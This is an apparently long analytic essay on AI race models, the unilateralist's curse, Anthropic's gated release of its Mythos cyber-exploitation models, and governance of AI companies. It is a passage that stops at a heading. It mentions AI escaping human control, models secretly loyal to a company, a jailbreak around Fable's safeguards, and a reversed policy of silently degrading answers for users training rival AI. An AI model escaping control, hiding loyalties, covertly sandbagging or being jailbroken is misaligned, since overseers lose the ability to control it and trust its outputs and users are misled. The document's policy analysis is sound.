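*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later papers start from. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

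Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can keep first place only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

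For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 allow a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. It would prefer to do so, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.32 if it let the leader win.

Adding teams makes the lead smaller. If each of n teams has a capability that is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. A team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero.

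On these numbers, merging five teams into two removes only 16 points of risk, and merging the last two removes the remaining 67. A single Western AGI project that still had to compete with China would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

The percentages depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure, so they are not forecasts. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, the two-team risk falls from 67 to 42 percent. Halving enmity has the same effect. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face about the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1, so making rivals less hostile can help as much as reducing their number.

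Armstrong and his co-authors suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model and considers a promise by firms to share extreme profits, which would give the losers a stake in the winner's success.

### Knowing how far ahead the others are

In the 2013 paper's model, teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, a result that surprised the authors. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk for two teams is 50 percent if they know neither team's capability and 67 percent if they know both. Teams have the most reason to cut corners when they know they are equally capable.

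It is less clear whether teams that know their own capability should also know their rivals'. Making capabilities public is more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78 percent if capabilities are private and 67 percent if they are public.

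Private knowledge also creates the model's only case in which more teams reduce the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

The highest score always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a race between two states that the weaker one sometimes wins. In its model, when capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is larger unless small leads nearly always decide the race, so in most cases public information is safer than private.

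The Manhattan Project is an example of how secrecy can prolong a race. The United States did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

### Racing at a loss

Teams in the Armstrong model differ in ability and choose only how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes it less likely that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

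In one race model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm that speeds up improves its own chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances. A single firm has no rivals, so it has less reason to hurry.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

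Suppose ten firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 150. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. A firm that drops out still has an expected loss of 75, because the other nine will carry on. A firm that stays in also has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 5 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, so its expected loss is 70 and it keeps racing. A lone firm facing the same risk and payoffs would not build AGI, because even with a certain win it would expect to lose 25, and it would lose nothing by not building.

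*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar set of conditions the "suicide region". Its suggested remedies include legal liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and prize-sharing, which reduces the reward for being first.

The calculation depends on rivals continuing to race even if one party holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for countries, and argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a country that holds back gains some safety because its opponent becomes less likely to race. RAND, a research organisation that has modelled an international race, expected incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

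Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested several policies besides mergers. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe in markets below the critical size, because firms can put more into safety, but raises it in larger markets. A limit on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

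A government project that put safety first could also help, even though it would add another competitor. It might reach AGI itself, and it would encourage private firms to be more careful. A company that convincingly committed to going slowly would have a similar effect on its rivals. The claim is only that these measures help in some environments. Both depend on rivals believing that the cautious developer will stay cautious when it starts to fall behind.

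### From two developers to five

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a quantitative model of a race among AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Gan took the baseline from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent figure is an assumption, and the model shows how the risk changes when the number of labs or the rules change.

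With two labs, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. Four or five labs finish in under 15 months, and the risk rises to 81 percent. A lone lab would take 69 months, with a risk of 6 percent, and so would several labs that followed a common rule maximising their joint profits.

Gan's explanation depends on how much safety a lab must gain to accept a month's delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percent. In a three-lab race, each lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3 percent. Most of the difference arises because a delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize, and a small part because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

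Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the paper on market size, had earlier reached a different conclusion about additional rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. Being more careful than that player lowers a competitor's chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so everyone ends up equally reckless.

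Two players are the worst case in this model, provided that every player fears catastrophe more than it values winning. A competitor with nine rivals gains little from loosening its restrictions slightly, because it will probably lose anyway, but with only one rival, the same change is much more likely to decide the contest.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues: disaster risk | Gan: catastrophe risk | Polborn: temptation to loosen restrictions (two players = 100) |
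|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 53% | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 89 |
| 5 | 83% | 81% | 64 |

The first column of results uses an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. The last column applies when the prize is very small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

Gan and Polborn disagree mainly because they treat the danger differently. In Gan's main case, each of five labs contributes a fifth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that speeds up raises the total by only a fifth as much as if all five did. In Polborn's, a player that becomes more reckless than the rest raises the danger as much as if all the players did. Polborn's version suits a disaster that any one system could cause, such as an AI escaping human control, but it leaves out the possibility that five equally reckless developers are more likely to cause an accident than two.

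Merging five developers into two is therefore a doubtful way to improve safety. It helps considerably in Gan's model and modestly in Armstrong's, but may do harm in Polborn's.

### Rivals that hold back

In Gan's calculation, a common rule lowers the risk as much as a monopoly would, with several labs still in business, as long as the rule limits speed. Requiring each lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5, lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

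One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's main three-lab case, if one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. If it slows only slightly, they barely respond, and if the prize for winning were smaller, they would speed up. Gan's view of lone restraint is less hopeful than that of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors.

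In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a rule requiring it. Their firms can change speed at any time and react to each other, whereas the firms in Gan's model choose a level of research and keep to it. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

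The more dangerous the technology, the easier it is for the firms to cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances at half the speed of all-out development. If the rate of disaster during a race is below 0.5 (in the model's own units), each firm does better by racing, and no safe pace lasts. Above 1, always racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safe pace. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 when safety knowledge advances at nine-tenths of full development speed.

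Between the two thresholds, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would be better off holding back. But in an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so the race continues.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can build a hidden lead before the firm reacts. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. This conclusion differs from Armstrong's because his teams choose their safety level once. They cannot punish a rival later, so they use information about the rival only to decide how much safety to give up. For companies that release models every few months, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms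 can respond to each other over time seems more realistic, and it favours requiring them to disclose what they have built internally.

Sharing the research itself might do more. Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more limited exchange, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain over nuclear weapons. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the exchange works only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes.

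A weak second developer may not add much danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a country that is well behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, a leader whose advantage exceeds its rival's enmity can choose complete safety.

Competition can even make firms release products too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it privately first. When being first is valuable and private tests are good, both may release too early. But if their products share the same flaws and private tests are poor, each may wait for the other to try its product on the public. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, so the results apply more to faulty software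 than to an irreversible catastrophe.

All the race models above also assume that safety makes a team less likely to win. Armstrong's formula subtracts a team's safety level from its score. If customers paid enough extra for safe products, or good engineers refused to work for careless firms, safety would add to the score and competition would raise it. This is the race to the top that Forethought describes, and it works only where customers can judge safety. For example, a bank can tell whether a model leaks customer data, but not whether the developer's next model will try to escape.

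### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can be more dangerous than one even if none of them is racing or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which each member can act alone and wants only the common good. If the action is harmful, the member who most underestimates the harm is the one who acts. A larger group is more likely to include someone who underestimates the harm badly enough to act.

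If each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, the risk is 5 percent for one actor, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten. For example, ten companies might each have to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If any one of them publishes, such a model becomes public even if the other nine refuse.

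This result depends on the companies' judgements being independent. Ten companies that read the same test results and hire from the same universities will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements were identical, the risk would be 5 percent however many companies there were.

The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block an action. If ten governments must all approve a useful medical AI, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody gets it. The veto in the United Nations Security Council, which Baruch wanted to remove for atomic violations, works this way.

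Having several developers helps when the danger is excessive caution. If each developer has a 30 percent chance of wrongly shelving a good product, a monopolist would deprive the public of it 30 percent of the time, while two independent developers would do so only 9 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, makes the more general claim in its title.

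Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people in this situation should share their evidence, demand a higher standard of proof before acting alone, or defer to the group. None of these measures requires a single developer. If three independent parties had to decide on a release by majority vote, and each had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful release would be about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a lone developer. The argument therefore supports making dangerous decisions jointly rather than leaving them to a monopolist.

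### The careful monopolist

The case for a single developer in these models depends on how that developer behaves. Armstrong's model assumes that the developer wants to avoid disaster and can reduce the risk to zero by choosing full safety (s = 1). A real developer might lack that motive or be unable to eliminate the risk.

A monopolist may not want as much safety as the public does. Choi and colleagues found that a sole firm would release its product at the right time for society if the ratio of the harm that falls on others to the harm the firm pays for equaled the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm would have to pay for a third of any harm. No company could pay a third of the cost of a global catastrophe. Its owners would suffer too, but they would be a few people among billions, so a monopolist would still tend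 to release too early.

The developer would also need to be very patient. To reach Gan's figure of 6 percent risk, it would have to spend 69 months on work it could finish in 18. If it would delay no more than a year, the lowest risk it could reach is 47 percent. Governments and shareholders have seldom waited four extra years for a product that already seemed to work.

A developer that wants safety may also be wrong about how to get it. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. In an early American hydrogen bomb test, the model was wrong, and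 the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because physicists had treated one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel as nearly inert. Having no competitors would not have corrected that mistake, though a second team checking the calculation might have.

The models also leave out what the winner does with its power. Apart from the losers' disappointment, they treat any AI that works as intended as a success, whoever controls it. Suppose that ending a race would lower the risk of disaster from 15 to 5 percent, but that the sole developer would have a 20 percent chance of seizing permanent control. If permanent control by a small group is half as bad as a disaster, the gain and the loss are equal. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about a single AGI project often disagree about what the real ones are.

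Having several developers does not remove this danger if the race ends with one winner, as it does in Armstrong's model. Competition then only postpones the monopoly, which goes to whichever team took the most risks for its level of skill. Several developers can limit one another's power only if the first to finish gains less than a monopoly, which would also give each of them less reason to race.

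## Anthropic's Mythos models: one company decides who gets access

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. The race models end when one team wins, but Anthropic was only ahead of its rivals by a few months at most, and it had to decide who could use Mythos.

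### What Mythos Preview could do

Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a machine. A working way to attack a vulnerability is called an exploit. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to take skills that few people had, so many went unnoticed for years.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several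 flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, nobody could have kept the capability limited to a few parties for long, because every leading developer is trying to build a better coding model.

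### Whom Anthropic let in

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among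 those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access.

On 9 June Anthropic announced two successors. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that passed certain high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 was only for approved organisations. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anyone can therefore buy a product with the dangerous capability, and only the safeguards prevent them from using it.

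Since October, security workers have applied for fewer restrictions through a programme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks or more |
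| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | No target |

An individual researcher can get first-tier access with an identity check and a description of the work. A testing firm that wants second-tier access must run background checks and show proof of competence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. For the third tier, an organisation must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what the second tier would not let it do. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

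A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It therefore writes the rules, judges the applicants and decides who has broken the rules. It describes sharing the judging of applicants with the government only for the highest tier.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

The partners' results are the most impressive but also the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that they found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But companies often fix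 their own software without announcing it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that outsiders can measure only the project's work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

That part has gone more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November stood as follows:

- Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities.
- Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.
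- Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, most of them without an independent check.
- Maintainers had fixed 629 of those, or about one in eight.

The security company VulnCheck has been the project's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the running totals. In two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Cornelißen thought part of VulnCheck's criticism misread the figures, and the 217 leaves out many fixes that Anthropic counts elsewhere. Even by the larger count, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

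VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained 1,654 duplicates. Most of this discrepancy comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a flaw as real even if somebody else has already reported it. The percentage therefore measures whether the model understood the code, not whether the maintainer needed the report. The rate may be lower among findings still waiting for review, because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious first.

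The model is less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic also began a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports.

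VulnCheck reports that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number is weak evidence either way, because a programme that got flaws repaired before attackers learned of them would produce the same result.

Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code did better. In three weeks, users of a security product built on a public Claude model fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

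In November, Anthropic cut the time it waits before disclosing a vulnerability from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). There is good reason to hurry, since attackers with their own models may find the same flaw. But the new deadline is also a safety standard that an AI developer set for other people, many of them volunteers who were already behind.

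### The case for a private gatekeeper, and the case against

Anthropic argued for restricting Mythos Preview on the grounds that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. If everyone had received it in April, attackers could have started at once, while defenders would have needed weeks or months to find flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes. Mozilla had the staff to use its head start and made 271 repairs. The argument is weaker for a volunteer project that cannot keep up with the reports, because a lead of a few months helps only to the extent that somebody fixes the worst flaws in that time.

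Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a similar system for its own models, as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors were among the companies that wanted access. Three others, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. All five run or protect software that many people depend on, so safety alone could explain why Anthropic chose them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Restricted access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep making money from models they consider too dangerous for general release.

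The programme was also small for its purpose. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a broader objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier".

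Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the worse problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision. He also argues that secrecy is bad for safety, because fields such as aviation and medicine became safer when many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

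Konwinski proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power to work at the frontier and access to the best models. He admits it would not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would help with the loss of outside expertise that worries opponents of a single developer, but it might not settle a case like Mythos. If it built a model that could break into most servers, its managers would also have to decide whom to trust with it, though they would have fewer customers and competitors to think about. Anthropic has similarly suggested that an independent body might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term.

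### The government's part

Three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described as the only way to comply quickly.

The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new models. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models,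 but said this should happen through a transparent process based in statute.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page records the return of Fable 5. The episode is evidence that Anthropic answered to the government, which overrode all the company's decisions about access with one letter. It also shows the weakness of relying on one supplier, since defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 lost it in an evening.

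Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Department of War over military use of its models. The company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case went on.

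In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call this dispute a "warning shot". They reserve "extreme" for cases in which AI gives a small group power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and nobody can reverse the result. Neither side came near that, but each had reason to fear the other's control. A company that can refuse an army is a check on the state, though voters did not choose it. If the government can punish such a refusal, it may remove that check, and it may itself want to use AI for surveillance.

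In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a joint statement, published on 2 December, on the move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes that should withstand quantum computers.

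With Mythos, Anthropic could at least argue that attackers would soon have the same tools, so defenders needed them first. Giving defenders a head start is harder when the weakness is in a widely used code, because replacing the code takes far longer than fixing one program. That makes the agency's wish for secrecy easier to understand. But secrecy would also leave the agency, which has its own uses for broken codes, as one of the few parties that knew what the companies had found.

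### How long the lead lasted

On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. At least one competitor had one much sooner. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. This was two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and eleven weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Axios added that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models.

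Open-weight models matter more for gatekeeping, because a developer cannot take back published weights or check who uses them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

On 14 August Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 for Mythos 5. So Anthropic's lead over open models in finding flaws had lasted a little over four months from the launch of Glasswing,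 while its lead in exploiting them was still large.

Z.ai also restricted access at first, holding back its new model's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic and OpenAI could require applications for access to their own models, but the least restrictive capable developer decided when the public would get something similar.

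Leads in general ability are about as short, and even the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind in early December. In Anthropic's comparison of its November models with their rivals, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a software engineering test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a test of business tasks by 53.9 to 51.4.

Mythos therefore gave Anthropic a first-mover advantage and some months of unusual influence over other people's security, but nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals' progress limited the company's power more than any rule about access did.

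### How a lead of months could become dominance

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting and risk, doubts that competition will continue to work this way. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) accepts that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But she argues that when AI does most of the work of improving AI, each better model would speed up work on the next, so the same gap in time would become a much larger gap in capability, as in Bostrom's argument about modest leads.

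Cotra thinks that if a company leads by a few months around the time AI matches human researchers at AI research, there is a good chance it would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Defenders already need AI to find flaws as fast as AI can exploit them. With a gap that wide, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude," because no other company's system would be good enough at finding those flaws.

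The company could then gain power by selling its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on systems that might secretly be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep the best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The short leads of 2026 do not refute this, because Cotra's argument concerns a feedback loop that may not be strong yet. If rivals start taking longer to match each new model, or match it only after the leader has moved much further ahead, that would be a warning sign that the loop may have begun. Even then, anyone who expects, as Paul Christiano does, that inventions spread faster than their makers can exploit them will think dominance unlikely.

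One response would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra admits that this conflicts with her other main concern, that AI systems might escape human control, because a tighter race leaves less time to make them safe. She also doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely. She prefers two other measures:

1. The law would require a company to sell to anyone any model that it uses internally.
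2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training in a different loyalty.

The first measure conflicts with what Anthropic did in April, when it was using Mythos Preview to scan other people's software while refusing to sell it to the public. Cotra's rule would have required Anthropic to sell the model to the public, including attackers, or stop using it. The later split between Fable and Mythos is a possible compromise, since the public can buy the underlying model with some abilities blocked. But Anthropic and its approved customers can still do things that other buyers cannot, and a company could widen that difference until the rule had little effect.

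Cotra's second measure would let a company withhold a dangerous model, but outsiders would find it harder to check than whether a model is for sale, because a secret loyalty might appear only when somebody gives the right order. She says both measures would need a third party to verify compliance. That inspector would have to see the models a company uses internally and how it trained them, which is much more than Anthropic's customers can see now.

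## Who controls the company: OpenAI, Anthropic and open global investment

If one AI company pulls far ahead of the rest, a lot will depend on who can give it orders. A government can, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Day to day, a chief executive runs the company and answers to a board of directors, which answers to whoever elects it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave some of the power to elect directors to people who were not supposed to profit from the company. Bostrom's model of open global investment relies more on shareholders, who could live almost anywhere.

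### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI began as a response to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

A month later Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. The plan would have kept AGI away from Google but left the hardest decisions to five unelected people. OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit, without the committee.

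By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that AGI would cost far more than a charity could raise, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would have control at first but that this would "change quickly". Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, answered that his terms gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they did not want a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board in February 2018.

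Everyone in this exchange was bargaining for power, so the accusations should not be taken entirely at face value. But the founders had found a real difficulty. They all agreed that nobody should control AGI alone, but could not agree on whom to trust with the company that would build it.

### The promise to stop competing

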